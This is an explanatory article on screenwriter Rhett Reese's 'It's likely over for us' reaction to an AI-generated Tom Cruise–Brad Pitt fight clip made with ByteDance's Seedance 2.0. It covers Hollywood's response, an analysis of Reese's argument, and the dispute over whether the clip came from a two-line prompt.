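# Rhett Reese's "It's likely over for us": a screenwriter's reaction to the AI Cruise–Pitt fight clip, and the replies to it

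## The clip, the screenwriter's post and the first ten days

On 11 February 2026, the screenwriter Rhett Reese wrote on X, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us," above a 15-second AI-generated video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt in a fistfight. By "us" he meant people who work in film. The Irish director Ruairi Robinson had made the video with Seedance 2.0, a video generator from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Neither actor took part. Reese also predicted that one person at a computer would soon make films indistinguishable from Hollywood's. Over the next ten days, the actors' union, several studios and ByteDance responded to such clips, while writers and critics argued about whether Reese was right.

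Reese writes big commercial films. *Viral AI video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt leaves Hollywood flabbergasted* (Stenzel, 2026) credits him with all three *Deadpool* superhero films and *Now You See Me: Now You Don't*. He also co-wrote the zombie comedy *Zombieland* and its sequel. Robinson, a Dublin-born science fiction filmmaker, has worked on a smaller scale. He was 48 when The Times published *Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified* in March 2026. He directed the feature *The Last Days on Mars* and was nominated for an Oscar in 2002 for his short film *Fifty Percent Grey*.

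### Fifteen seconds on a roof

The clip that Reese saw has no dialogue. Cruise and Pitt, both in black, face each other across a bare concrete space above a city at twilight. *When Pitt Fought Cruise* (Barmack, 2026) describes an opening in which Pitt steps forward and his jaw tightens while Cruise waits, coiled. The camera arcs, a punch lands and a counterattack follows. The two trade blows and duck as the clip cuts quickly between angles, until Cruise ends the fight with a roundhouse kick (mxdwn, 2026). Crisp sound effects and haunting music accompany the action.

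Reporters described the setting of the fight differently. The New York Times' *Why an A.I. Video of Tom Cruise Battling Brad Pitt Spooked Hollywood* (2026) places it on a crumbling rooftop, Stenzel on a Los Angeles overpass, TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* (2026) in the ruins of a city bridge, and mxdwn on a downtown balcony. The set is vague enough to be any of these. No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* criticized that vagueness and described the clip as two famous people on a boring roof who seemed to be pulling their punches, but it found the lighting and the flow of movement startlingly close to a high-budget action film.

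Robinson's caption began, "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2." A prompt is the written instruction a user gives an AI system. Robinson then joked that if the people who kept announcing that Hollywood was "cooked", or finished, were right, maybe those people were cooked too. Kotaku (2026) printed the full caption and reported that a software developer doubted the clip was made from two lines of text alone.

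On 11 February Robinson posted another version, in which the actors speak. The generated Pitt accuses Cruise of killing Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender who died in jail in 2019, and calls Epstein "a good man". The generated Cruise replies that Epstein knew too much about "our Russia operations" and that Pitt must now die too. In further variations, the pair fight a robot and Pitt fights a zombie ninja with a sword. Some later coverage confuses the clips. The Times, for instance, attributes the Epstein version to the two-line prompt, but Robinson made that claim in his caption to the wordless version, which is the one Reese reposted.

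Robinson told The Times that he had made the video "as a dumb joke" and that his reaction to the result was "Oh shit." He gave that account weeks later, after facing a great deal of anger, so it may flatter him, but it fits the flippant caption. More seriously, he said that many people "have had their heads in the sand" about what was coming, and asked why anyone making a Marvel film would spend seven months simulating water when a prompt could generate something comparable in minutes. He and Reese thus had similar views about where things were heading. He asked his critics whether he should "be killed for typing two lines and pressing a button", as reported in *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement*.

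### What Seedance 2.0 takes in and puts out

Seedance 2.0 generates short videos together with their speech, music and sound effects. ByteDance's technical paper, *Seedance 2.0* (2026), gives a length of 4 to 15 seconds and a native resolution of 480p or 720p, below full high definition (1080p). Robinson's clip was therefore as long as a single output could be. One output can contain several shots with cuts between them, so a user could produce a fight shown from many angles without editing.

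In text-to-video generation, the user supplies only words. ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) includes a sample prompt of well over a hundred words for a figure-skating scene. The prompt specifies a low shot of the blades on the ice, a small mistake by the man in the middle of a spin, a steadying look from his partner and a deep-blue dress. Two lines of text can specify very little of this detail. If Robinson's caption left nothing out, the model produced nearly all of the choreography, camera movement and cutting in the Cruise–Pitt fight, which is a large part of why the caption startled people who knew how such scenes are made.

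In reference-to-video, a user can add up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips to the text prompt to guide features such as a face, a movement, a camera path or a voice. In one of ByteDance's examples, the first image is a storyboard, three more show the character, the setting and the props, and the text asks for a 15-second film that combines them. When the reference is footage, this is usually called video-to-video. A fight made that way could copy its moves from footage of real stunt performers, in which case the 15-second clip would be much weaker evidence of what the model can do from a text description alone.

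The release date of Seedance 2.0 depends on what counts as a release. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* described a version open to a limited group of users. People were sharing Seedance 2.0 clips on X by 9 February, judging from a post reproduced in RTÉ's *Has one Irishman's 15-second AI video killed off Hollywood* (2026). The technical paper dates the official release in China to "early February". ByteDance's announcement, which refers to a recent launch, is dated 12 February, after Robinson had posted. *Top Hollywood screenwriter warns TikTok’s new tool is at the gates* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the tool was still available only in China on 16 February. ByteDance later added it to its editing app CapCut for paying users in the United States and many other countries, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*.

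### From 10 to 20 February

Robinson posted the wordless clip on Tuesday 10 February, US time. Copies of the post embedded in news stories are dated 11 February, most likely because of time zones. Reese reposted it on the 11th. He confirmed in the replies that he was not being sarcastic, as GamesRadar+'s *Deadpool and Wolverine writer thinks this Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise AI* noted. Later that day he posted his prediction about one person at a computer, which ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026) reported. After several people had commented, he also explained that he was terrified by the prospect and had not meant to sound flippant.

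On Thursday 12 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major American studios, accused ByteDance of using copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" and told it to stop. TheWrap's *MPA Demands Seedance 2.0 Halt ‘Infringing Activity’ After Viral AI Video* and TechRadar both date the statement to Thursday. Ortutay dates it to Tuesday, which looks like a mistake, since Robinson's clip had barely appeared by then.

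The Hollywood Reporter, a trade publication, reported on Reese's X posts at about the same time. mxdwn's report cites The Hollywood Reporter as its starting point. In India, The Free Press Journal's *Brad Pitt & Tom Cruise AI Fight Video Goes Viral* quoted the "over for us" line on the morning of 13 February.

That Friday SAG-AFTRA, the union of some 160,000 American actors, broadcasters and other performers, condemned the use of its members' voices and faces. Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, and Paramount sent its own over the weekend. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards. TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman* gives this order of events and dates the reply to Monday 16 February, while Ortutay dates it to Sunday. Both may be right, because Monday morning in Beijing is Sunday evening in the United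 States.

The New York Times published its interview with Reese on the same Monday. He told the paper that the video had sent a "cold shiver" up his spine and that he could see it "costing jobs all over the place". On Friday 20 February the MPA followed its public statement with a cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

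View counts for the video vary widely, partly because they come from different days and partly because there were two popular clips. TheWrap reported more than 1.2 million views for the wordless clip on 12 February, and IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt* gave 1.3 million within 48 hours of posting. Stenzel reported 1.4 million on the evening of the 13th, and TheWrap 1.7 million in the week of the 16th. The Epstein version had already overtaken it by the 13th, with more than 3 million views. A figure of four or five million for "the Cruise–Pitt video" probably adds the two together. The wordless clip gained only about half a million views on X between the MPA's statement and the following week, when newspapers around the world were writing about it, so many people must have come across it through the coverage.

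### Why this post travelled

Seedance clips were all over social media that week. Users had made a new ending for *Game of Thrones*, a reconciliation between the feuding rappers Drake and Kendrick Lamar, and a scene in which the vengeful girl from *The Ring* climbs out of a television to pet a cat. Robinson's clip had two of the most recognisable faces in cinema, a kind of scene that studios spend heavily on, and a repost from Reese. The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* dates the video's viral spread from that repost, and TechRadar also credits Reese with giving it more traction. By the weekend, Nick Schager was calling it the biggest film in release, and perhaps of the year, in The Daily Beast's *Tom Cruise vs. Brad Pitt AI Fight Is Hollywood’s Worst Nightmare*.

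Reese's prediction was unusual because it came from a successful insider. Declarations that Hollywood was finished had mostly come from AI enthusiasts, the people Robinson's caption teased, and were easy to discount. Reese wanted them to be wrong. He told The New York Times that if he had a magic wand he would make AI go away, at least in creative fields. People reasonably tend to believe a statement that runs against the speaker's own interest, but a sincere speaker can still lack expertise. Reese knows what a professional fight scene looks like and what studios pay for, but as a screenwriter he has no special authority on how quickly video models will improve. Not everyone in the business agreed with him about the clip. Simu Liu, who starred in Marvel's martial-arts film *Shang-Chi*, mocked the fighting, and GamesRadar+ described much of the industry's response as bafflement.

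The studios had their own reasons to keep the story in the news. They had faced a similar situation in the autumn of 2025, when OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2, but most of them had pressed OpenAI privately. TheWrap argued that ByteDance was an easier target because it had no comparable partnerships in Hollywood and its best-known product, TikTok, competes with films for people's time. The studios also had contract talks with the unions due later in 2026, and a strong public defence of human talent could help them there.

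On the same Tuesday that Robinson posted his clip, Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, published an essay of about 5,000 words on X. Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, compared the moment to February 2020, when only a few people were talking about a virus overseas that would change life within weeks. He thought most readers were in a "this seems overblown" phase about AI. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026) reported that the essay had 73 million views by Thursday morning, with a warning that X's numbers are not always reliable. That is about fifty times the count for Robinson's video a day later. The technology writer Om Malik, in om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), was sure that very few of those people had read to the end.

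Nothing in Reese's posts suggests that he was answering Shumer, and the clip alone is enough to explain what he wrote. Shumer's essay had more effect on Reese's readers than on Reese. They had spent two days hearing that AI was about to upend office work, and now they had a 15-second example from a familiar industry and a frightened professional who worked in it. TheWrap made the connection at the time, describing AI and job losses as again the topic of the day after warnings from people in technology. Shumer's essay also drew replies like those Reese was getting. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing Matt*, granted that AI could complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible.

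## What Reese claimed, step by step

Reese gave his view in a handful of posts on X and one newspaper interview between 11 and 16 February 2026. For most of that time he was answering strangers, and his remarks can look inconsistent because he expected "amazing stuff" from the new tools but was also terrified of them. Across these remarks, he made a fairly definite prediction about films and a vaguer one about jobs.

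### The posts and the interview

Reese first posted his widely quoted line, "It's likely over for us", without explanation. He then clarified in the replies, "I meant that the way things are is over." GamesRadar+ printed that explanation on 12 February. Most of the coverage left it out, though Reese never again explained "over" so directly.

Reese made his prediction about one person at a computer in reply to a fan who had told him that the video "looks like shit", according to The A.V. Club's *Deadpool & Wolverine writer thinks Hollywood's "over" after seeing another crappy AI video*. He wrote that "in next to no time" a single person would be able to make "a movie indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases". Several reports left out the rest of the post, which The Express Tribune's *Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt AI fight video prompts warning from screenwriter* printed. In it, Reese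 conceded that if the person was no good, the film "will suck". If the person had "Christopher Nolan's talent and taste", it would be "tremendous", and he expected someone like that to come along rapidly.

Reese used Nolan, who directed *Inception* and *Oppenheimer*, as shorthand for a great director, so his point doesn't depend on whether Nolan agrees. Nolan is still an odd choice, because he is known for staging stunts and effects in front of the camera where other directors would use a computer. He also thinks younger generations are rejecting AI slop, a dismissive name for low-quality AI-generated material, according to Gamereactor's *Christopher Nolan says younger generations are "utterly rejecting" AI slop*.

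Shortly afterwards, Reese wrote about who would benefit. He said Hollywood "has long been a gatekeeper" that keeps young and poor people away from "creative levers". He predicted that young people with no capital who wanted to impress Hollywood would use tools like Seedance, and that there would be "young Chris Nolans" among them. This post expresses no fear, and next to his prediction about one person at a computer, it could pass for advertising. The A.V. Club dismissed that earlier prediction as a talking point that AI boosters had been repeating for years.

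Reese had also commented on his own trade by 12 February. He suspected, though he said he "could be wrong", that many screenwriters were using AI heavily to write and that many executives were using it heavily to assess writers' submissions. He joked that people were sitting back while AI "critiques what it just created". He gave no examples, and the remark is best taken as gossip from someone well placed to hear it.

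Reese seems to have written the frightened post after all of these. *Hollywood Studios Slam AI Tool That Created Video of Tom Cruise* (Briscuso, 2026) places it two days after the first one. Reese wrote that he was "not at all excited about AI encroaching into creative endeavors" and that people he loved were "facing the loss of careers they love". He added, "I myself am at risk." The clip had impressed him "because it is so professional", and scared him for the same reason. His "glass-half-empty view" was that Hollywood was about to be "revolutionized/decimated". He said he was "shook", but that anyone who truly thought the clip was unimpressive slop had nothing to worry about.

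In his interview with The New York Times, Reese spoke for "all of us who work in the industry" and called the video "nothing short of terrifying". He said that having AI write a screenplay would be cheaper than having him write one, and "that's where the terror comes from". This appears to be his last widely reported comment on the subject. In July, the Miami Herald's *China-backed AI tool behind fake Brad Pitt fight making Hollywood inroads* described how Seedance had fared in the business since the clip. The only screenwriter's reaction it quoted was "terrifying", from February.

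### What "over" and "us" mean

"Over" could mean that Hollywood will cease to exist, that it will survive in a different form, or that it will carry on while many of the people in it lose their careers. "Us" could also mean several things: screenwriters, everyone who works in film, or Hollywood as a whole, including the studios.

The A.V. Club and GamesRadar+ chose the most dramatic reading for their headlines, that Reese had declared Hollywood itself "over", although GamesRadar+ printed his milder explanation a few lines further down. Reese also made his original remark sound stronger in the frightened post, where he quoted himself as having written "It's over", leaving out "likely" and "for us". The Week read him more carefully, as warning of a threat to many film careers, and KinoCheck's *Tom Cruise Fights Brad Pitt* took "us" to mean Hollywood's creative minds.

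Reese's other posts suggest that he didn't expect the industry to disappear. In the post about gatekeepers, the young filmmaker uses AI "to impress Hollywood", which assumes that Hollywood still exists and is worth impressing. "The way things are is over" also implies that something else follows. Reese seems to have meant both that the industry's present form would end and that many careers would end, and "revolutionized/decimated" combines both claims. But an industry can change its methods completely and employ as many people as before, as film largely did when it replaced celluloid with digital cameras. Much of the disagreement with Reese is about whether transforming the industry would also end many careers.

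By "us," Reese very likely means film workers of every kind, since he refers in the interview to people who have "devoted our careers and lives" to the industry. Studios do not fit that description, and a studio that could get its scripts for less would gain from the change he fears. Screenwriters alone would be too narrow a group, because the clip most obviously imitates the work of stunt performers, camera crews and visual effects artists. So he is claiming that the present way of making films is probably ending and that many of the people who make them will lose their careers as a result.

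### The argument in six steps

Reese never set his reasoning out in order. With the gaps filled in, it runs like this:

1. The Cruise–Pitt clip is of professional quality. *Stated, in the frightened post.*
2. One person made it with almost no work. *Not stated in his reported posts. This comes from the caption that Robinson put on the video.*
3. Soon a whole AI-generated film will be indistinguishable from a studio release. *Stated, in the reply to the fan.*
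4. One person will be able to make such a film, and a gifted person will make an excellent one. *Stated, in the same reply.*
5. Studios will choose the cheaper route. *Half stated. Reese says that AI would be cheaper than he is and leaves the studios' choice to the listener.*
6. Many people will lose their careers. *Stated, in the frightened post and the interview.*

Reese's argument shifts from video to screenwriting at the fifth step. His example of a cheaper route is a screenplay, which a studio would get from a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude, not from Seedance. The convincing fight scene he had relied on until then is no evidence that a machine can write a good script. Reese may well have had other reasons to think it can, including his suspicion that colleagues were already using AI to write, but he did not give them to the newspaper.

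His confidence also varies. He hedged his claims about the fate of Hollywood and the habits of his colleagues with "likely", "could be wrong" and "glass-half-empty", but not his prediction that one person will soon make a film as polished as a studio's. That prediction is the furthest from his own trade.

### What would confirm or refute each step

The clip's quality is the easiest of Reese's claims to check because the clip already exists, though he and the fan who disliked it offered only impressions. Stunt coordinators and editors could watch short fight scenes, some from released films and some from Seedance 2.0, all with unfamiliar faces, and say which were generated. Reese would be right if they did little better than chance, and wrong, at least about professional viewers, if they could nearly always tell. They would have to watch on a large screen, since flaws are harder to see on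 a phone and the model's native output is below full high definition.

Reese was too generous to the sceptics when he told them they had nothing to worry about. Someone can think the February clip is poor and still expect the models of 2028 to be good. A low opinion of the clip is a reason to doubt his timing, but only a weak reason to doubt the direction he predicts.

Robinson could show how much work the clip took by publishing his prompt, any images or footage he supplied with it, and the number of attempts he made. If he doesn't, someone else could run a two-line prompt through the same version of Seedance a hundred times and count how often it produced a comparable fight. The discard rate, the share of generated clips that a user throws away as unusable, matters because one good result from two lines is much less impressive if it came after sixty bad ones. Repeating the test with Cruise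 and Pitt themselves would be difficult, because ByteDance tightened its rules after the clip spread and, as Briscuso reported, suspended the uploading of images of real people. Kotaku reported that one developer thought the camera movement was too realistic for a video generator working unaided. If he was right and footage of stunt performers guided the model, Robinson still made the clip cheaply at a desk, but he did so with the help of the people whose jobs are in question.

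Reese predicted a whole film that nobody can tell from a studio release. He must have meant "indistinguishable" in finish, with faces, movement, sound and continuity that match those of an expensive production, because his remark about untalented makers implies that such a film can still "suck". He also wrote "what Hollywood now releases", so the comparison is with the studio films of early 2026, even if studio films look better in 2030. A fair test would show an audience a generated feature alongside ordinary releases, without telling them how it was made, and ask them to pick it out.

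Character consistency would be a better intermediate sign to watch than clip length, because films consist mostly of short shots. Consistency means that a person keeps the same face, clothes and build across hundreds of generated shots. Clip length affects how many clips a film needs. At 15 seconds each, a two-hour film needs 480 clips even if every one is usable. Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July 2026, generates up to 30 seconds at a time, which halves that number, and users can extend the result to several minutes, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026).

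Reese's prediction that this will happen "in next to no time" sets no deadline, so no amount of waiting can strictly refute it. Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame* and sits on the boards of several AI companies, did set one in April 2023, when he said that a fully AI-made film would arrive within two years. Three years after he said it, Landymore (2026), in *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted There Would Be*, could therefore point out that nothing close to an AI-generated blockbuster had reached cinemas. Testing Reese's prediction in the same way requires choosing a deadline for him. February 2029, three years after the post, would be generous. If no such film exists by then, he was wrong in any ordinary sense of "in next to no time".

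The claim that one person will be able to do all this is easier to confirm than to refute. One excellent film by one person would confirm it, though the count would have to include the composer, the editor and any performers whose footage guided the model. Refuting it would require many gifted people to try with good tools and fail, and even then Reese could reply that the right person had not come along yet. The nearest case so far may be Kavan Cardoza, who makes the fantasy series *The Chronicle of Bones* alone, using Seedance. He puts an episode of up to 30 minutes on YouTube each month, and the Miami Herald reports an average of three million views per episode. That is good evidence that one person can tell a long story with generated video and find an audience, but view counts don't show whether viewers would mistake it for a studio production.

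Studios would confirm that they prefer the cheaper route if they released films in which they had used AI to save money by replacing people they would otherwise have hired. This is hard to observe. *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Mike Bennion, a filmmaker, said a Hollywood production short of cash had asked him whether AI could fill the gap at a lower price. He would not name the film or the studio. The Miami Herald also quoted Joel Kuwahara, an animation producer on early seasons of *The Simpsons*, as saying that many studios had not approved Seedance but were allowing its use "with a wink and a nod". Robinson made a similar allegation about streaming services in the week of his clip. All three men use AI or work close to people who do, and none of them named a production. Their accounts are still reason not to treat a studio's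 silence as proof that it is not using AI.

It would count against Reese if studios had AI that was cheap and good enough and still kept paying people for years, which they might have reasons to do. The New York Times noted that after the 2023 writers' strike, the Writers Guild won guarantees that AI would not encroach on its members' credits and compensation. A generated screenplay may therefore save a studio less than Reese assumed. Bradley Russell, who wrote the GamesRadar+ article, did not believe that filmmakers or stars would accept a "hollow recreation" to save money, and cited the backlash against Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actor. He allowed that AI might bring shortcuts in production. That concession matters more than he seems to have noticed, because such shortcuts save money by cutting work that people used to be paid for.

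Amit Jain, who runs Luma, an American company that sells a competing video generator, was even firmer. He said there was "no way" Disney would use ByteDance's Seedance for the next *Snow White*, because of the political and copyright risks. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he is right, Disney could get the same savings from an American supplier, so his objection applies to Seedance but doesn't refute Reese's general point.

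Duke University reports that production jobs fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, the month the clip appeared. A further fall would therefore be weak evidence by itself that AI is ending careers. Better evidence would be a steeper drop in the work that generated video can replace than in other work, or smaller crews on productions that use AI than on similar ones that do not. Steady employment several years after studios had widely adopted AI would refute Reese's claim. Tracking individuals would also help, because gaps between jobs are normal in film and Reese was talking about people who leave the business for good.

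### How the steps can fail separately

These claims are separate, so a reply that refutes one may not refute the others. For example, AI might be used to make a film that no one can tell from a studio release, but it might still take a team of fifty to write, generate, select and edit it. Reese would then have been right that such a film was coming but wrong that one person could make it at a computer.

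Gifted individuals could also make excellent films alone without ending anyone's career in Hollywood. Cardoza hopes a major studio will turn his series into a film, much as Reese's young filmmaker sets out to impress Hollywood. If a studio does so in the usual way, it will hire a cast and crew, and his solo work will have created jobs. But viewers' time is limited, and if enough people spend their evenings watching films made by one person, studios will earn less and employ fewer people, even if they never use AI themselves. Reese did not mention this possibility, although it follows more naturally from his prediction about one-person films than job losses from studios cutting costs do.

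However, careers can disappear even if no feature film is fully AI-generated, because AI only has to do part of the work acceptably and for less money. Doug Liman's film about the creator of Bitcoin uses AI-generated locations and AI adjustments to its actors in place of reshoots, according to The A.V. Club. Reshoots mean extra days of paid work for a crew. A film made this way still has a human director and human stars, so it would not count towards Reese's prediction about one person at a computer, but a camera assistant who would have worked on the reshoots still loses that work. Reese's fear for careers therefore depends least on the prediction that made his posts famous, and sceptics who show that AI cannot yet make a whole film have not shown that those careers are safe.

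## Was it really a two-line prompt?

Robinson's own caption is the only evidence that one person made the Cruise–Pitt clip with almost no work. Aron Peterson, a writer and software developer who has also worked in film production and visual effects, disputed it on his website, Shokunin Studio, on about 18 February, a week after Reese reposted the clip. He argued that Robinson must have given Seedance more than two lines of text. He thought the model had copied a fight between two real stuntmen and replaced their faces with the actors'. Nobody has settled the question, and the answer matters less to Reese's fears than many of Peterson's readers assumed.

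### How footage guides a generated clip

In reference-to-video, the user supplies files and writes a prompt specifying what the model should take from each one. According to Adobe's *Generate videos with Seedance* (2026), Seedance 2.0 also works from text alone. A finished clip has no label showing which method its maker used.

Suppose a filmmaker wants Cruise and Pitt to fight on a roof and has footage of two stuntmen sparring in front of a green screen. The footage sets the timing of each punch, the positions of the bodies in the frame, the camera movement and, if someone has already edited it, the cuts. Photographs of the actors determine the faces. The text prompt only needs to mention the roof, the black clothes and the twilight. The model fills in the rest, such as skin, cloth, concrete, the city below, consistent lighting and the sound of the blows.

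Seedance 2.0 can use such footage as a motion reference, generating a new video that imitates the movement, or it can edit the footage itself, changing selected parts such as the people and keeping the rest. ByteDance's evaluators tested both methods for the technical paper, *Seedance 2.0*. Clips made from a motion reference scored 2.64 out of 5 for how closely they matched it, which was higher than every competitor tested but well short of a faithful copy. Edited clips scored 3.79 for matching the reference material and 3.75 for leaving the rest of the footage unchanged. If the Cruise–Pitt clip follows a stunt performance blow for blow, Robinson probably used editing, and the camera movement and cuts would then come from the stunt footage too.

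References also make a short prompt more natural, because the text doesn't have to describe everything. ByteDance's prompt for its storyboard example is under fifty words, less than half as long as the one for its skating scene. Robinson could have typed two lines and uploaded a stunt clip and two photographs. His description of the prompt would then be literally true but leave out most of what made it work. Peterson asked him whether the input was "actually 2 lines, green screen video footage, and face references too."

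### Peterson's case and how it spread

*The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham* (Redmond, 2026) quotes Peterson on why he had suspected a "bog standard video to video workflow". He found the camera movement convincing, and he considered AI generators very bad at realistic camera moves, especially handheld ones. He also noticed that Cruise and Pitt pull their punches and sometimes react to blows that clearly miss. Actors do this to avoid hurting each other, but Peterson saw no reason for generated fighters to do it.

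His main evidence came from Seedance's website. He wrote that it took him ten seconds to find green-screen footage there of two stuntmen performing the same choreography, which the site had used to demonstrate an anime-style fight. He put the two fights side by side in a YouTube video. He concluded that someone had filmed stuntmen from several angles, generated a clip for each angle and joined the clips together "for marketing".

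Peterson wrote that the evidence "appears to show" this, and he was more cautious in a later addendum to his post. Others were less careful. Kotaku called the clip "probably still snake oil". The television writer David Slack wrote on Bluesky that, like most AI hype, "it was a con". Redmond accused Seedance of faking the result to build hype, and added that Reese had not commented as of 20 February.

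All of them relied on the same blog post by Peterson. The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* tried to check his account but could not find the stunt footage on Seedance's site, where every link to further examples returned an error. Its writer wondered whether the footage was behind a paywall. He accepted Peterson's account anyway after seeing the comparison video; he had guessed at the same explanation in his first report on the clip.

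A match between the two fights isn't enough to show that ByteDance faked the clip. If the company had put sample footage on its website, Robinson could have used it like any other customer. Peterson's evidence is about what went into the clip and doesn't show that ByteDance commissioned it.

### The camera and the punches

Peterson's view of handheld camera work was fair for the models of 2025. Seedance 2.0 was a large improvement, at least according to the company that makes it. ByteDance's evaluators rated the quality of motion in clips generated from text alone, on a scale of 1 to 5:

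| Type of scene | Seedance 1.5 | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced camera movement | 2.31 | 3.77 |
| Special camera shots | 2.08 | 3.92 |
| Editing rhythm | 2.43 | 4.21 |
| Intense sports motion | 2.00 | 3.79 |
| Physical feedback | 1.69 | 3.46 |

The paper also lists handheld "breathing", the slight sway of a camera in someone's hands, among the effects new to version 2.0. On Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous clips, the model ranked first for text-to-video on 8 April, 79 points ahead of Google's Veo 3.1. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means voters would pick it over Veo about 61% of the time. Neither result concerns fistfights in particular, and advanced camera movement scored only 2.71 when the model started from a still image. Even so, by February 2026 a convincing camera move was no longer good evidence that a clip had been filmed with a real camera.

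Peterson also found it suspicious that the clip lacked the errors he had seen in other Seedance demos. Lance Ulanoff did find faulty physics, and bodies that sometimes moved as if they had no bones, in virtually all the clips he watched for TechRadar's *I've been watching Seedance 2.0 videos so you don't have to*. But a viral clip is not a random sample. ByteDance's evaluators gave about 10% of text-only clips the top mark for motion. If Robinson's clip is of that standard, ten attempts would give him about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one that good. This is a rough guide, because the 10% covers many different prompts and Robinson may have run one prompt repeatedly. He didn't say in his caption how many attempts he made.

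The number of angles is also weak evidence, because a single Seedance output can include cuts. The clip is exactly as long as the maximum for one output, which fits a single generation slightly better than a set of joined clips.

No Film School had noticed the pulled punches before Peterson did and found them funny because no real people were involved. A video model learns what a fight looks like from footage of fights. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* notes that ByteDance has not disclosed its training data, but if the data include films and television, most of the punches in them missed, because stunt performers are trained to miss convincingly. A model that had learned from their work would produce pulled punches without any footage to guide it, so Peterson was wrong to treat them as a sign of real performers. The model may also be bad at rendering contact. Physical feedback, which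 presumably covers how bodies and objects respond to force, was among its five lowest motion scores out of thirty.

### The matching choreography

The green-screen footage is much better evidence. If two fights contain the same blows in the same order and with the same timing, they almost certainly have a common origin. There are several possibilities:

- **Robinson used the footage as an input.** This is the simplest explanation. By Peterson's account, the footage was on the website of the tool Robinson was using, and ByteDance had already used it to guide another fight.
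- **The model had seen the footage in training.** It would then have had to reproduce a whole sequence of moves from two lines of text that did not ask for them. That seems unlikely, but outsiders cannot check it while the training data remain secret.
- **The green-screen fight was itself generated.** The launch page from ByteDance carries a note that the people used as references in its demos are "either AI-generated or properly licensed". The note may not cover the demo Peterson found, but the two stuntmen may never have existed. Robinson could still have used them as an input. Alternatively, someone could have made the green-screen version from Robinson's clip, since the model can replace people and backgrounds in existing video.
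- **The match is looser than Peterson thought.** Screen fights draw on a fairly small stock of punches, blocks and kicks, and a few shared moves would prove little.

The first explanation is the most likely if the match is as close as the comparison video led The A.V. Club to believe. It would help a lot to know when the green-screen footage first appeared on the site. If it was there before 10 February, Robinson could have used it, but if it appeared afterwards, it may derive from his clip. Peterson published about eight days after Robinson, so his discovery alone doesn't show which came first.

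### Robinson's account and his other versions

ARY News reported that Robinson's variations on the scene changed the dialogue, character details and camera angles but kept the setting and core choreography. Separate text-to-video runs normally produce different fights, even from the same prompt, so something other than the text probably kept the moves the same. It could have been stunt footage, or Robinson's first clip fed back into the model as a reference. The variations are therefore decent evidence that he used references at some point, but they reveal little about how he made the original.

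The choreography also changed somewhat between clips. The wordless clip ends with Cruise's kick, while in the Epstein version, according to The Times, he forces Pitt to the ground. *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope* (Pulliam-Moore, 2026) describes further clips in which the Cruise double fights humanoid robots and zombies. Replacing Pitt with a robot is an ordinary editing task, so the robot clips fit either account. The fight with a sword-wielding zombie is harder to reconcile with the theory that one piece of stunt footage guided all the clips, because a sword fight needs different moves.

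The Times published its interview with Robinson in March, after Peterson's post. It repeated that he had typed a two-line prompt and added that the model produced the video "minutes later". This is the newspaper's wording, not Robinson's, and it doesn't mention references or failed attempts. It also describes the Epstein version, not the wordless clip. Robinson came closer to claiming that he had used nothing else when he complained about being attacked for "typing two lines and pressing a button", but he was replying sarcastically to angry people, not explaining his method.

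Ulanoff suspected that creators who claimed to have used a "single prompt" were being somewhat disingenuous, so he questioned Christopher Gwinn, a digital creator in Hollywood who had posted a comedy short in the style of the 1960s. Gwinn had developed all the shots from one AI-generated image. He described the action in each shot to Seedance, which generated most of the dialogue, and he sometimes changed a line and ran the prompt again. He then cut the results together in ordinary editing software. His case shows that a casual-looking clip can take a lot of work, though he had not claimed to use a single prompt, and it proves nothing about Robinson.

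### Trying it from text alone

Nobody appears to have published a controlled attempt to reproduce the Cruise–Pitt fight from two lines of text. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives a price of $0.30 per second through one provider, so a hundred 15-second attempts would cost about $450. The test would work just as well with invented faces. Using the actors' real ones has probably become even harder since August, when ByteDance reached an agreement with the MPA on protecting film and television content, according to Фильм Про's *Как Голливуд заставил создателей TikTok защищать лица Брэда Питта и Тома Круза*.

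The closest published example may be a clip on ByteDance's launch page, generated from text alone, of a duel between a swordsman and a "blademaster" in a rainy bamboo forest. The prompt runs to about 110 words and specifies the camera moves, the slow motion and the moment when a hat splits open. The fighters charge, clash once and land back to back. The prompt describes much less fighting than the Cruise–Pitt clip contains, yet it gives far more detail than would fit in two lines. ByteDance also chose which result to show.

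Seedance 2.5, released in July, makes a text-only version more plausible. ByteDance demonstrated it with a text prompt for a continuous handheld shot that follows a singer from her dressing room to the stage. In another demo, a Peking opera scene, ByteDance used images for the performers and the setting but described an aerial flip and an exchange of blows only in text. These demos are only indirect evidence about the clip, because it was made with the model's predecessor.

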